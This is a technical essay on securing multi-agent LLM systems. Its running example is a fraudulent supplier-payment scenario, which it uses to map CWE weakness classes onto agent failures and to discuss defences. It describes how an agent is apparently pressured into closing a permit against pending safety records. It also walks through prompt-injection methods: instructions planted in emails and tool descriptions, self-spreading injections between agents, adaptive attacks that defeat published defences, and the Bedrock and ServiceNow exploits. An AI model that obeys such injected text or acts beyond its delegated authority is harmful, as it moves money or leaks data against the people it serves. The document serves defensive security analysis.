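| CWE-807, Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision | A protection mechanism depends on an input that an untrusted party can change to get around it | Best fit for the decision to pay |
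| CWE-501, Trust Boundary Violation | A product mixes trusted and untrusted data in one data structure or message | Fits the "Checks" field |

CWE-807 fits the decision to pay because the rule "pay a new account only if finance approved it" is a protection mechanism, and the thief supplied the input that satisfied it. The entry also suggests the right remedy, taking the approval from finance's own records. However, it covers only cases involving an untrusted party. If a trusted clerk had written "finance has probably approved this" and the checking agent had dropped "probably", the payment would still be unapproved, but CWE-807 would describe the cause poorly.

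CWE-501 describes a mistake made earlier, when the handoff was designed. The "Checks" field holds a result from the firm's database next to a claim from the supplier's email, with nothing to tell them apart. Separate fields would fix the message but not the model's context, which mixes all sources. Applied to the context, CWE-501 covers any agent that reads outside text, however careful its developers, so it gives them little to correct.

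CWE-348 covers relying on a source when a better one was available. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear simulated case. According to a summary, a building had passed every inspection, but the source records showed that a fire-safety reinspection was still pending. The agent read those records and then, under pressure from a simulated user, closed the permit anyway. The payment agent has no better source to consult, so its reliance on a single handoff fits CWE-1293 more closely. A second agent would count as another source only if it had independent evidence, not if it had just read the same email from the thief.

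CWE-349 is hard to apply here because the firm had asked the intake agent to report what the email contained, so the supplier's statement was not extraneous. The mistake was to give the statement the same standing as the database result. CWE-351 comes closer, but only after someone has decided that "reported" and "confirmed" are different types and that the message format must distinguish them.

None of the six entries describes a component that rewrites a claim and drops its verification status. An analyst could label the case as a chain, with CWE-501 as the primary weakness and CWE-807 as the resultant one. A developer who followed those labels would separate the fields and look up the approval, which would have stopped this payment. But the labels give the developer no reason to examine what happens to a claim when an agent summarises it.

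### Keeping the status with the claim

Provenance records address that omission. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes PROV, a general provenance model from the web standards body W3C. PROV connects *entities* (pieces of data), *activities* (processes that use or produce them) and *agents* (the people or systems responsible). In the example, the sentence "finance approved the change" is an entity, the summarising is an activity, and the checking agent is the agent responsible.

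Database researchers also ask where a value originated, which records justify it and how the system constructed it. The thief's claim originated in the email and went through two rewrites, but no record justifies it.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, makes the same distinction with separate links for derivation and support. A derivation link records that one text was transformed from another, while a support link records that one text gives grounds for accepting another. The checking agent's sentence derives from the email, but the email does not support it, because a supplier's statement is not evidence of what the firm's finance department did.

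The links also differ in reliability. Ordinary code can log that the email was in the context when the model wrote its summary, but a person or another model has to infer afterwards which sentence the model relied on. Wang and colleagues rank the agent's own account of its sources as the weakest evidence, since a model can cite a passage it did not use.

For the invoice system, a record with a verification status could look like this:

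```
Claim:       finance approved the new account
Said by:     sender of email 4417 (Verhoeven's mailbox)
Reported by: intake agent
Status:      unverified, do not pay
Needed:      approval record in the finance system
Decided by:  finance department
Meanwhile:   hold the payment and ask finance
History:     checking agent shortened the wording, 5 October
```

The code around the intake agent creates the record with the status "unverified". Only a function that has found finance's approval record may change the status, and it stores the approval number and the time of the check. The models can read the status but have no tool for changing it. The time matters because finance could approve an account on 5 October and withdraw the approval before the payment on 30 October, so the code should check for the approval again just before the transfer.

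An agent may shorten a claim's wording when it summarises, but the code attaches the original record to the new text. A sentence that draws on several claims gets the weakest status among them. Since the code cannot determine which claims the model drew on, a cautious system has to assume it drew on every claim in the context, as systems with information-flow labels do.

Four fields in this record, from "Status" to "Meanwhile", are based on those Sun and colleagues used to repair damaged handoffs. Restoring all four reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only the stop label reduced them from 81.2% to zero, while stating only the missing requirement left them at 73.4%. Stating what an unverified claim forbids evidently helps. But the instruction to obey explicit blockers made this result more likely, and other agents may not follow a label as closely.

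### Who reads the status, and what it costs

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, measured how closely models follow such labels. They built 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. They inserted a proposition into each context, labeled once as a trusted current record and once as an untrusted external note, and kept everything else the same. Across five open-weight models, switching the label changed 5.4% of the choices when the proposition conflicted with the correct answer and 1.7% when it supported the correct answer.

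The models made errors in 6.7% of choices without the inserted proposition. A conflicting proposition raised the rate to 12.2% if it carried the trusted marker and 9.5% if it carried the untrusted one, so the untrusted marker reduced the text's effect but did not remove it. These prompts included an explicit policy on which sources may decide. Without the policy, the error rate for untrusted conflicting propositions was 14.9%. The benefit ranged from 18.1 percentage points for Mistral to none for DeepSeek. Liao and colleagues designed the tasks as a stress test, and their markers were only text in the prompt.

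Naming the speaker helped even less in the software experiment. Louck and colleagues rewrote each description as a quotation from its publisher, and the attack still succeeded in 72 of 72 trials with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The model's output repeated the attribution and then treated the claim as true. With a general warning that nobody had checked the descriptions, the attack succeeded 51 times. With a note on the false sentence itself and an instruction not to base the choice on it, the attack succeeded three times. When the team's software deleted the sentence, the attack never succeeded. For the invoice system, this suggests that the code behind the transfer tool should check the status and block the payment itself.

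Louck and colleagues decide which sentences to delete with a test of *standing*, meaning a speaker's entitlement to make a claim about a given subject. If *s* is the speaker, *u* the party that the claim is about and *p* the kind of claim, the test accepts the claim when

*s* = *u*, or *s* ∈ AUTHORITY(*p*).

AUTHORITY(*p*) lists those who may make claims of that kind about others. The test would reject "finance approved the change" from Verhoeven without anyone having to check whether finance did. It would accept Verhoeven's statement of its own account number, even though here a thief wrote it from Verhoeven's mailbox, so the clerk would still need to telephone. The code must also identify the original speaker. If it treated the checking agent as the speaker because that agent signed the handoff, and the firm had listed that agent as an authority on approvals, the thief's claim would pass.

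In the software experiment, combining this test with deletion stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and changed none of 348 ordinary choices. It added one model call and about 13% to the cost of a decision. Extracting the claims from prose was the difficult step. Two models that did this flagged six and four of the same 600 ordinary pairs, but agreed on only two. A true security warning about someone else's package would also fail the test unless the registry had listed the warning's author as an authority.

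Almost everything the agents in the invoice system write depends in some way on a supplier's email, so most of it would count as unverified under the cautious rule for summaries. Staff would then have to confirm many harmless claims, or the firm would have to decide which claims matter enough to hold a payment. Checking only the approval and the account number would keep that work small. The records would also keep suppliers' messages and bank details for longer.

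The records need protection too, because anyone who can change a status can release a payment. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signing or other tamper protection in the published descriptions of the systems they reviewed.

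## Prompt injection as a weakness class

The thief's email contained a false claim but no instruction. Suppose it ended instead with a sentence telling any software that reads it to record the new account as confirmed and to copy the sentence into its own report. If the intake agent's model complies, it has followed an instruction from outside the firm. This is *prompt injection*, a term that dates from 2022. The injection is *direct* if the attacker types the text into the system, and *indirect* if the attacker leaves it somewhere the system will read it, such as an email, a web page or a file.

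### The CWE entry

MITRE's *CWE-1427*, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model fail "to distinguish between user-supplied inputs and developer provided system directives". CWE uses *neutralise* to mean making input safe for the component that receives it, for example by rejecting the input or encoding dangerous characters.

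The entry is a base weakness, and analysts may use it to label vulnerabilities. Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and MITRE published it that November. MITRE had already added an example of prompt injection to CWE-77, the command injection class, which became the new entry's parent. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a copy of the entry from version 4.20, gives its status as "Incomplete", meaning important parts are still missing. For version 5.0, MITRE revised only the entry's examples. GCVE lists 29 vulnerabilities that cite the entry.

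| Mitigation listed under CWE-1427 | MITRE's rating |
|---|---|
| Sanitise input that users control, and treat it as untrusted | High |
| Build prompts so that the model can tell outside input from the developer's text | Moderate |
| Train the model to disregard malicious input and keep secrets | None given |
| Monitor the output with a separate component, often called a guardrail | None given |
| Fine-tune the model to handle dangerous input better | None given |

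The entry's relatives show what is unusual about it.

| Entry | What the program builds from outside input |
|---|---|
| CWE-74, the parent of CWE-77 | Any command, data structure or record for another component |
| CWE-77 | A command |
| CWE-89 | A database query in the language SQL |
| CWE-1427 | A prompt for a language model |

The names of the first three refer to "special elements", such as the semicolon that separates two commands, while the name of CWE-1427 refers only to "input". In an example that appears in both CWE-1427 and *CWE-77*, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, and the attacker types an ordinary English sentence with no special characters after one of the entry numbers. MITRE's fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits. That works because legitimate input always has this form, but the intake agent has to accept emails in any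 wording.

Detection methods differ too. MITRE rates automated static analysis as highly effective for command injection, but for CWE-1427 it lists only design review and tests that run known attacks against the system. This is probably because every agent that reads outside text has a route from that text to the model, so a scanner that looked for such routes would flag every such agent. MITRE also advises repeating each test several times, because the same input can produce different outputs, and testing again whenever the model changes.

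### Why a query can separate command from data

Suppose the checking agent's database tool looks up a supplier's account by name and builds its query like this:

```
query = "SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

Apostrophes mark where a piece of text begins and ends in SQL. If the name is `Verhoeven Packaging`, the database looks for one supplier. If it is `x' OR 'a'='a`, the first apostrophe ends the text early and the database receives this query:

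```
SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since "a" always equals "a", the database returns every supplier's account. Part of what should have been a name has become part of the condition. The standard fix is a *parameterised statement*:

```
query = "SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?"
run(query, name)
```

Here the database works out the grammar of the query before it handles the name. Let *a* and *b* be the programmer's text before and after the input, *v* the input, and *T* the grammatical structure that the database derives. In the faulty version,

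*T* = parse(*a* + *v* + *b*),

so the input can change the structure. In the parameterised version,

*T* = parse(*a* + ? + *b*), and the answer is run(*T*, *v*).

The input can now change the answer but not *T*. The question mark is a placeholder for a value, and an apostrophe inside that value is an ordinary character, so a supplier name like O'Brien also works correctly.

A prompt has no equivalent of that slot, because a language model has no parsing step that fixes the role of each part in advance. The model computes each new token from P(*x* | *a*, *v*, *b*), and any token of *v* can affect the result. Code can stop outside text from turning into the special tokens that mark the operator's text, and MITRE recommends keeping such syntax out of user input. This doesn't stop the sentence in the supplier's email, which is plain English and works without a forged marker.

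Parameterised statements do not check whether a value is true, so a thief's account number goes into the database intact. They also protect only the query that uses them. If one program stores a supplier's name safely and another later pastes it into a query, the name can change the second query. Programmers call this *second-order* SQL injection.

### Whether the two differ in kind

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers against treating prompt injection as another form of SQL injection. The argument, which David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, set out as the centre's technical director for platforms research, runs as follows:

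1. Fixes for SQL injection and similar flaws enforce a difference between instructions and data that the underlying system already has.
2. A language model has no such difference built in. It only predicts the next token.
3. Filters, special training and markers around the data therefore try to add the distinction from outside, and may never stop every attack.
4. A developer who expects a complete fix will choose the wrong protections.

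David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders may always be able to trick into misusing its authority. A firm can reduce the likelihood and the damage, but if it cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. David C also cites SQL injection as a warning. It became public in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites whose owners had done little to protect them. David C says it is now rare in websites, which seems optimistic, since MITRE still ranked it second in its 2025 Top 25. Its persistence despite a known fix makes the comparison worse for prompt injection, which has no such fix.

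In a research note to its *CWE VIEW* of weaknesses in AI products, MITRE writes that the division between control and data is "not necessarily as deep" as AI researchers think. CWE mostly describes insecure behaviour, whether it comes from a design, a line of code or a model's data. CWE-1427 can therefore be classed with the other injection weaknesses even if nobody ever finds a complete fix.

The two positions are compatible up to a point, because MITRE is classifying mistakes and David C is writing about remedies. However, a base entry should be specific enough for a developer to infer how to prevent the weakness, and prompt injection's resemblance to command injection misleads developers about prevention. Under CWE-77, MITRE advises developers to create commands statically if possible, meaning without outside input. The intake agent can't follow this advice because its prompt has to contain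 the supplier's email.

One reply to the NCSC's argument is to neutralise injected instructions in the system around the model instead of in the text. David C recommends doing this with ordinary code that restricts what the system can do, whatever the model produces. The firm could limit the intake agent's report to a few fields and have code check the format of each. Limiting the fields would also have kept out the thief's false claim. These measures apply MITRE's "CWE-" fix to the model's output instead of its input, but they would not stop the instruction from making the model output a different, equally well-formed account.

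David C also cites a stricter rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, under which a model that processes a party's text drops to that party's privileges. For example, a supplier may not transfer the firm's money, so an agent that has read a supplier's email may not transfer it either. CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich, enforces related limits in the code that carries out the model's plan.

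These measures reduce what an injected instruction can achieve, but the model may still follow it, so "neutralisation" overstates what they do. A developer would not learn of them from CWE-1427, whose listed mitigations include monitoring the output but not removing powerful tools from an agent that reads outside text.

### Emails and tool descriptions

In the invoice example, the instruction arrives as tool output when the intake agent opens the mailbox. CWE-1427 fits this case somewhat awkwardly. Its definition first refers to "externally-provided data", which includes the email, but then to "user-supplied inputs", and the supplier is not a user of the system. MITRE gives Wikipedia as an example of an external source and adds that such sources may be malicious. But in its notes for analysts, MITRE suggests that a different entry might fit if the product built its prompt from third-party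 sources it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection".

One can reasonably reconcile these statements by asking whether the product needed the source. The firm has to read its suppliers' emails, so its mistake lies in how it handles them, and CWE-1427 applies. If an agent loads instructions from a stranger's file that it had no need to trust, the mistake is loading them. The two mistakes can overlap. A GCVE record cites both CWE-1427 and CWE-829, the entry for including functionality from an untrusted source, for a flaw in Eclipse Theia, a platform for code editors. Theia let the files in a project replace the system instructions of its AI assistant, so an attacker could prepare a malicious project and wait for someone to open it. Combined with other features, this could lead to stolen data or to commands running on the user's machine. CWE-829 points to the simpler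 fix, which is not to load those files from an untrusted project.

A tool's description can contain an instruction too. In MCP, the server that offers a tool also supplies the text that explains it to the model. The server's owner could add an instruction to this text, for example to send a copy of every invoice to another address. The model reads the description whenever the tool is available, so the instruction can take effect even if the agent never calls that tool. The owner can also change a harmless description after the firm has approved the tool.

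Sanitising does little against a poisoned description, because the purpose of the text is to influence when and how the model uses the tool. However, a person at the firm can review the description, and code can store a cryptographic hash of the approved version, a short value that changes if the text does. The code then rejects any description with a different hash. This ordinary integrity check works better here than for email because descriptions seldom need to change. CWE-829 again seems the more useful label. The description comes from a developer, though not one the firm should have trusted, so the model has not confused a user's input with a developer's directive.

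### When one agent passes the instruction to another

An injected instruction can spread from one agent to another through their messages. The intake agent follows the instruction in the supplier's sentence and copies that sentence into its report. The checking agent's model reads the report, follows the same instruction and writes "account confirmed" in the "Checks" field. Both handoffs have valid signatures. The checking agent's failure could be a new instance of CWE-1427 or just a consequence of the intake agent's failure.

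If the firm repairs only the intake agent, this email does no harm, but the checking agent would still follow the same sentence if it appeared in a supplier's record in the database. If the firm repairs only the checking agent, the intake agent still copies the sentence, but the checking agent ignores it. Each agent therefore has the weakness independently of the other, and the attack exploits the two in sequence. Similarly, in second-order SQL injection, the program that pastes the stored name into a query has its own mistake, however the name got into the database.

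Small changes to the example can change which agent has failed or which weakness fits best. If the intake agent only quotes the email accurately, it hasn't followed the email's instruction, and only the checking agent has failed. If the intake agent follows the instruction by reporting "account confirmed" but doesn't pass the instruction on, the checking agent receives only a false claim. CWE-807, reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision, then describes the checking agent's failure better.

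The number of vulnerabilities an analyst should record depends on how many separate fixes are needed. If both agents get their prompts from one shared function, a single fix may repair both, and one record makes sense. If the agents come from different vendors, each vendor has something to fix. In GCVE's copy of the entry, CWE-1427 can be either primary or resultant in a chain. In the entry's example chains, prompt injection leads to a different type of weakness. In one framework, it lets an attacker make the server fetch any web address (CWE-918), and in a library for generating SQL, it lets an attacker run Python code (CWE-94). Calling the checking agent's weakness "resultant" would wrongly suggest that repairing the intake agent is enough.

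*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes injected instructions that spread from agent to agent. The four parts of the injected text made the receiving agent abandon its original instructions, gave it a task suited to its role, collected data along the way, and had it pass the whole text on. One agent could thus read a secret from a database and a later one could send it out. The text spread even in systems where agents did not see all of one another's messages.

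Lee and Tiwari also proposed a defence, *LLM tagging*, in which code labels each agent's message as written by an agent. The label greatly reduced the spread when combined with existing protections. Their experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, so they are evidence that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often current models would pass such text on.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

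David C is sceptical of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword an instruction. Marking outside text, for example with XML tags, can make attacks harder, but David C advises caution about any product whose seller claims it stops prompt injection. MITRE is more confident in places. In one example in version 4.19.1, an agent holds a secret token, and MITRE proposes adding an instruction not to reveal it. MITRE says this "significantly" mitigates the risk, then suggests the safer course of leaving the secret out of the prompt.

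*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and some against *jailbreaks*, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules. Some defences added warnings or markers to the prompt, some retrained the model, some filtered inputs or outputs, and some relied on a secret that the attacker was not supposed to know. The researchers attacked each defence with methods that used failed attempts to improve later ones. These included gradient descent, which uses the model's internal calculations to improve the attack, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers.

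The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For most of the defences, the developers had originally reported success rates near zero, largely because they had tested against fixed sets of attacks not adapted to the new defence. This is evidence against MITRE's "High" rating for sanitising, at least for free text. However, the attackers could try many times and adjust after each attempt, so the rates don't measure how often a single malicious email would succeed. The tests also covered defences and models from 2025 or earlier.

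However, David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, and failed calls may reveal it at an early stage. In the invoice system, a run of emails that make the intake agent produce malformed account numbers would be worth having a person review.

### Training models to rank instructions

The developer can also try to teach the model the distinction that its input format lacks. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the developer's system message above the user's messages, and the user's messages above tool outputs. They then generated examples with instructions at different levels and trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that agreed with the higher ones, and to answer as though it had never seen those that conflicted.

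After the team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way, its resistance to system message extraction improved by 63%, and its resistance to jailbreaks, which the training examples did not include, improved by more than 30%. It also refused some harmless requests. But training on examples only gave the model a tendency to resist. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked included models that other teams had trained to ignore instructions in text marked as data, and adaptive attacks defeated those models too.

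In a system of several agents, the authority a model gives a message also depends on where the code puts it. The intake agent's report contains the supplier's text, so it should rank lowest, with other tool outputs. But if the orchestrator delivers the report to the checking agent as a user message, even a model that has learned the hierarchy perfectly will give the supplier's sentence a user's authority. Similarly, if the code puts tool descriptions in the system message with the operator's instructions, such a model will give them the operator's authority.

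## Agents acting with another party's authority

The NCSC's phrase "confusable deputy" goes back to Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper describes how, about eleven years earlier, a compiler destroyed the billing records of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler wrote that file with the user's rights. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a file called STAT, in the system directory SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX. That directory also held the billing file, BILL. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The operating system allowed the compiler to open BILL because of the licence, and the debugging output replaced the bills.

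Checking identities did not help, because the user and the compiler were both who they claimed to be. The user had the right to run the compiler, and the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. Hardy also rejects having the compiler check file names, since some users might have legitimate access to files in SYSX. Requiring both the user and the compiler to have write access to a file would have protected the billing data, but it would also have prevented the compiler from recording statistics, because users had no right to write to STAT.

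Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred repair is a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would pass it a capability for the debugging file instead of its name. A user with no right to BILL could not pass a capability for it. According to UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, Unix programs can do much the same today by having a launcher open the debugging file and pass the open file to the compiler.

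### Four entries for misused authority

MITRE's *CWE-441*, Unintended Proxy or Intermediary, covers a product that forwards a request to an outside party without sufficiently preserving where the request came from. The request appears to come from the product. In MITRE's example, a program on a chip is not allowed to read certain protected registers, so it has the chip's memory-transfer controller copy them. The controller makes the request under its own identity, which is allowed to read them. MITRE's fix is to forward the identity of the program that started the transfer.

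This is narrower than Hardy's problem. Tymshare's operating system already gave the compiler the authority of the user who ran it, so the user's identity was not missing, but the compiler could not specify which authority to use. Strong mutual authentication, one of the mitigations in GCVE's *CWE-441*, would not have helped either.

MITRE dropped "Confused Deputy" from the entry's title in version 5.0, as it did with the common names of many other entries. MITRE notes that the term, read broadly, could describe a fundamental part of most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker, since a program with a flaw such as path traversal already has the right to open the files the attacker wants.

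Three other entries describe neighbouring mistakes.

| Entry | Mistake | Example in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-441, Unintended Proxy or Intermediary | A component passes on a request but not its origin | The bank would refuse the intake agent, but accepts its request from the payment agent |
| CWE-862, Missing Authorization | A component never checks whether the requester may do this | The payment agent knows that the intake agent is asking, and pays |
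| CWE-863, Incorrect Authorization | A component checks, but wrongly | The payment agent checks only that the intake agent belongs to the firm, and pays |
| CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges | A component has more rights than its task needs | The payment agent can send any amount to any account |

The fault in CWE-862 (missing authorization) and CWE-863 (incorrect authorization) is in the component that should check authorization, while in CWE-441 (confused deputy) it is in an earlier component that fails to pass on the information needed for that check. CWE-250 (execution with unnecessary privileges) may not give an attacker access, but it increases the damage an attacker can do.

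Analysts use these labels unevenly. Missing authorisation rose five places to fourth in the 2025 Top 25, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*. CyStack's *CWE-441* lists only 101 vulnerabilities under that class-level entry.

### The same payment under three designs

The firm never meant the intake agent to make payments. Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent request a transfer of 8,400 euros to a thief's account.

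In the first design, all three agents share one service account at the bank. The intake agent's code holds a credential that can move money, so an attacker who controls that code can make payments without the payment agent. The bank's check correctly allows these payments because the account is authorized to make them. CWE-250 fits best, and the remedy is to give the intake agent an account that can only read the mailbox. Until the agents have separate identities, the bank cannot identify which of them made a request.

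In the second design, each agent has its own identity and the bank refuses requests from the intake agent. The thief still gets paid if the payment agent passes the request on. If the firm relies on the payment agent to decide who may order payments, the weakness is CWE-862 when the agent doesn't check authorization and CWE-863 when it checks incorrectly. CWE-441 fits if the firm relies on a separate payment service to decide and the payment agent hides the request's origin from that service.

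Checking identity correctly may still not be enough. Even if the payment agent accepts orders only from the checking agent, the checking agent may be misled into passing on a request from the intake agent. Every invoice starts with the intake agent, so the firm can't refuse all requests that start there, and its rule has to depend on the particular payment.

The third design therefore uses a delegated credential. A payment service stands in front of the bank and pays only if it receives a credential naming the clerk who approved the payment, the agent that will make it, the amount and the payee. The thief's request fails even if it deceives all three models, because no credential names the thief's account. The service could still have ordinary flaws, such as CWE-863 if it checked the amount but ignored the payee, or CWE-862 if it skipped the check when retrying a payment. And if the thief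 deceives the clerk, the credential will be valid but name the thief's account.

### What a delegated credential contains

OAuth token exchange, which the internet standard RFC 8693 defined in 2020, is one way to issue such a credential. A program sends an existing token to an authorisation server and receives a new one for a particular use. Here the payment agent's code sends this request, shown in simplified form:

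```
grant_type:     token exchange
subject_token:  (the clerk's token)
actor_token:    (the payment agent's token)
audience:       payment service
scope:          create-payment
```

The *subject* is the party on whose behalf the agent will act, and the *actor* is the agent itself. The audience is the service that will receive the new token, and the scope is the kind of action. The server checks both tokens against the firm's rules and returns a signed token with these contents:

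```
iss:    the firm's authorisation server
sub:    accounts clerk
act:    payment agent
aud:    payment service
scope:  create-payment
exp:    2026-10-30 18:00 UTC
jti:    c81e04d7
authorization_details:
        type    supplier payment
        amount  EUR 8,400.00
        payee   NL00 EXMP 0000 0030 71
```

- `iss` names the issuer, whose signature the payment service verifies.
- `sub` and `act` name the clerk and the agent. Without `act`, the service could not tell the agent's payments from the clerk's own. RFC 8693 calls that arrangement *impersonation*, and the version with both names *delegation*.
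- `aud`, `exp` and `jti` let the payment service reject a token that is meant for another service, out of date or already used, as the matching fields did in the signed handoff.
- `scope` limits the token to creating payments, so it cannot, for example, change a supplier's record.
- `authorization_details` holds the amount and the payee. RFC 8693 has no fields for these, so the firm has to borrow this one from a later standard, RFC 9396.

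Like the signing key, the token should stay out of the model's context, because it normally works for anyone who has it.

If several agents exchange tokens in turn, the `act` claim can nest the earlier actors inside the current one. RFC 8693 requires services to treat the earlier names as information only and to base access decisions on the current actor. Investigators can use the list afterwards, but a firm that wants to refuse requests routed through a certain agent has to enforce this at the authorisation server.

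The standard also leaves it to that server to decide how much a new token permits. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, has a stricter rule. If *R*ᵢ is the set of rights after the *i*-th delegation, then

*R*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *R*ᵢ,

so an agent can pass on the rights it received or fewer, but never more. Capabilities in this design can also have a limited number of uses.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) states the general principle that authorisation should be an object whose scope another component can check, not an informal statement that someone approved an action. The payment agent discussed earlier relied on such a statement, "finance approved the change".

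### Frameworks that check the tool but not the values

Many developers build agents with a ready-made framework, so its default checks matter. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates two kinds of check. *Capability gating* decides which tools an agent has, and *per-call authorisation* decides whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values. "Capability" here means only access to a tool, without the exact scope of Hardy's capabilities. A payment agent with a transfer tool passes capability gating whatever account it names, and a format check would not catch a thief's account either.

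Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, read the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for connecting agents to its payment services. By default, all of them control which tools an agent can call, but none checks the values in each call against a policy and blocks calls that fail. Stripe's toolkit restricts the available actions and the permissions of its access key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Developers can add approval steps. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may make further checks.

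To test the default, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool for changing a merchant's payout account in a mock payment system. The test used a fixed tool call in place of a compromised model's output. The call named the attacker's account, and LangChain executed it. A companion test with LlamaIndex gave the same result.

The same call then went through ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote. It refuses a call unless the operator has listed the tool, every restricted value is on an approved list, and the amount is within a limit. For some tools it also requires a key that prevents the same action from running twice. ScopeGate refused the call because the attacker's account was not on the approved list.

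The fixed call shows how the framework handles a bad request, but it doesn't measure how often models make one. In a separate test, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini each attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials when the attacker presented it as a routine finance update. Across 27 models, the average rate of unauthorised attempts was 60.3% for cheaper models and 18.9% for flagship ones, though some models differed greatly from their group's average. All these scenarios come from one author.

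ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. It also stopped all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls. An earlier version had accepted "not a number" as an amount, because checking whether that value is greater than a limit always returns false. The tests are small, and ScopeGate's designer also designed them.

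Mellafe Zuvic does not claim a CVE against any of the frameworks. That seems right, because LangChain's developers cannot know which accounts a firm trusts. CWE-862 would better describe a finished product whose developer relied on the defaults. The approved list must also not come from any model's output, or the instruction that corrupts the call could corrupt the list. In the invoice system, a person would have to add each new supplier account. Even then, the list would not stop an unnecessary payment to an approved supplier if the amount was within the limit.

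### Two cases on commercial platforms

*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes an attack by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on a demonstration application on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications. In the application, a supervisor agent assigns work to three others that advise on energy use. Acting as an ordinary user of the chatbot, Unit 42 first worked out how the application passed requests on, then got the supervisor to describe the other agents. It then told the supervisor to send a message, unaltered, to the agent for solar panels. That agent called its ticket tool with the message and created a fraudulent ticket for a refund and free credits.

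Bedrock's prompt-attack filter and its preliminary check of user input were switched off. Amazon recommended the filter, and Unit 42 confirmed that it stopped every attack. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself and cited no CVE number or CWE entry in its account.

The usual repair for CWE-441 would not have helped here. The ticket tool could have identified the customer correctly, and that customer would still have been allowed to report a broken panel. The application needed to check whether the customer was due a refund, so CWE-862 fits the application better, with CWE-1427 for the injected instructions.

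The ServiceNow case involved two users with different rights. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can find one another and share a task. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. The user submitted a ticket with an instruction to add the text of a confidential ticket to it, using other agents if necessary. When an administrator asked an agent to process the ticket, the agents copied in the confidential text, and the user could then read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user the administrator role.

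Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the user who started the interaction, here the administrator. A delegation token naming the administrator as subject and the agent as actor would have allowed the same actions. It would have helped only if it had been limited to the task, for instance to reading one ticket and setting its category.

AppOmni reports that ServiceNow called the behaviour intended and clarified its documentation. Costello largely agreed about the cause, saying in *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (The Hacker News, 2025) that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" but the result of default settings. AppOmni advises customers to require a person's approval for powerful tools and to put agents with different duties in separate teams. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it has an interest in the finding.

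AppOmni's account gives no CVE number or CWE entry for this attack. ServiceNow patched another Now Assist flaw that Costello found, CVE-2025-12420, which let attackers impersonate users, according to Particle News' *ServiceNow discloses and patches critical AI platform flaw allowing user impersonation*. The difference is probably that the impersonation flaw was ServiceNow's to fix, while the ticket attack depended on how customers configured their agents. For the ticket attack, CWE-250 describes the agents' excessive rights, and CWE-441 describes how a low-privileged user's request ran with the administrator's privileges.

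### When the model chooses the capability

Mellafe Zuvic calls the gap in the frameworks a classic confused deputy, and much of the evidence supports treating agents as confused deputies. ScopeGate and the payment service would both stop the thief's transfer with ordinary code. In *ACaM*, Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) analysed the source code of 43 real agents and built working exploits for ten serious flaws, several of which needed no decision by a model.

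Hardy's repair is harder to apply to LLM agents. In the compiler, the programmer would specify in code when to use the capability for STAT and when to use the user's capability, and nothing a user typed could swap them. An agent's model chooses which credential to use on each run, after reading text from outside. Suppose the payment agent holds two valid credentials, one to pay Verhoeven now and one to pay a paper merchant once a delivery arrives. The merchant falsely claims by email that the paper has arrived, and the model uses the second credential early. The payment service accepts the request because the payee and amount are correct.

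Let *H* be the set of capabilities an agent holds and *A*(*c*) the actions that capability *c* permits. The agent can then do anything in

⋃ *A*(*c*), for all *c* in *H*,

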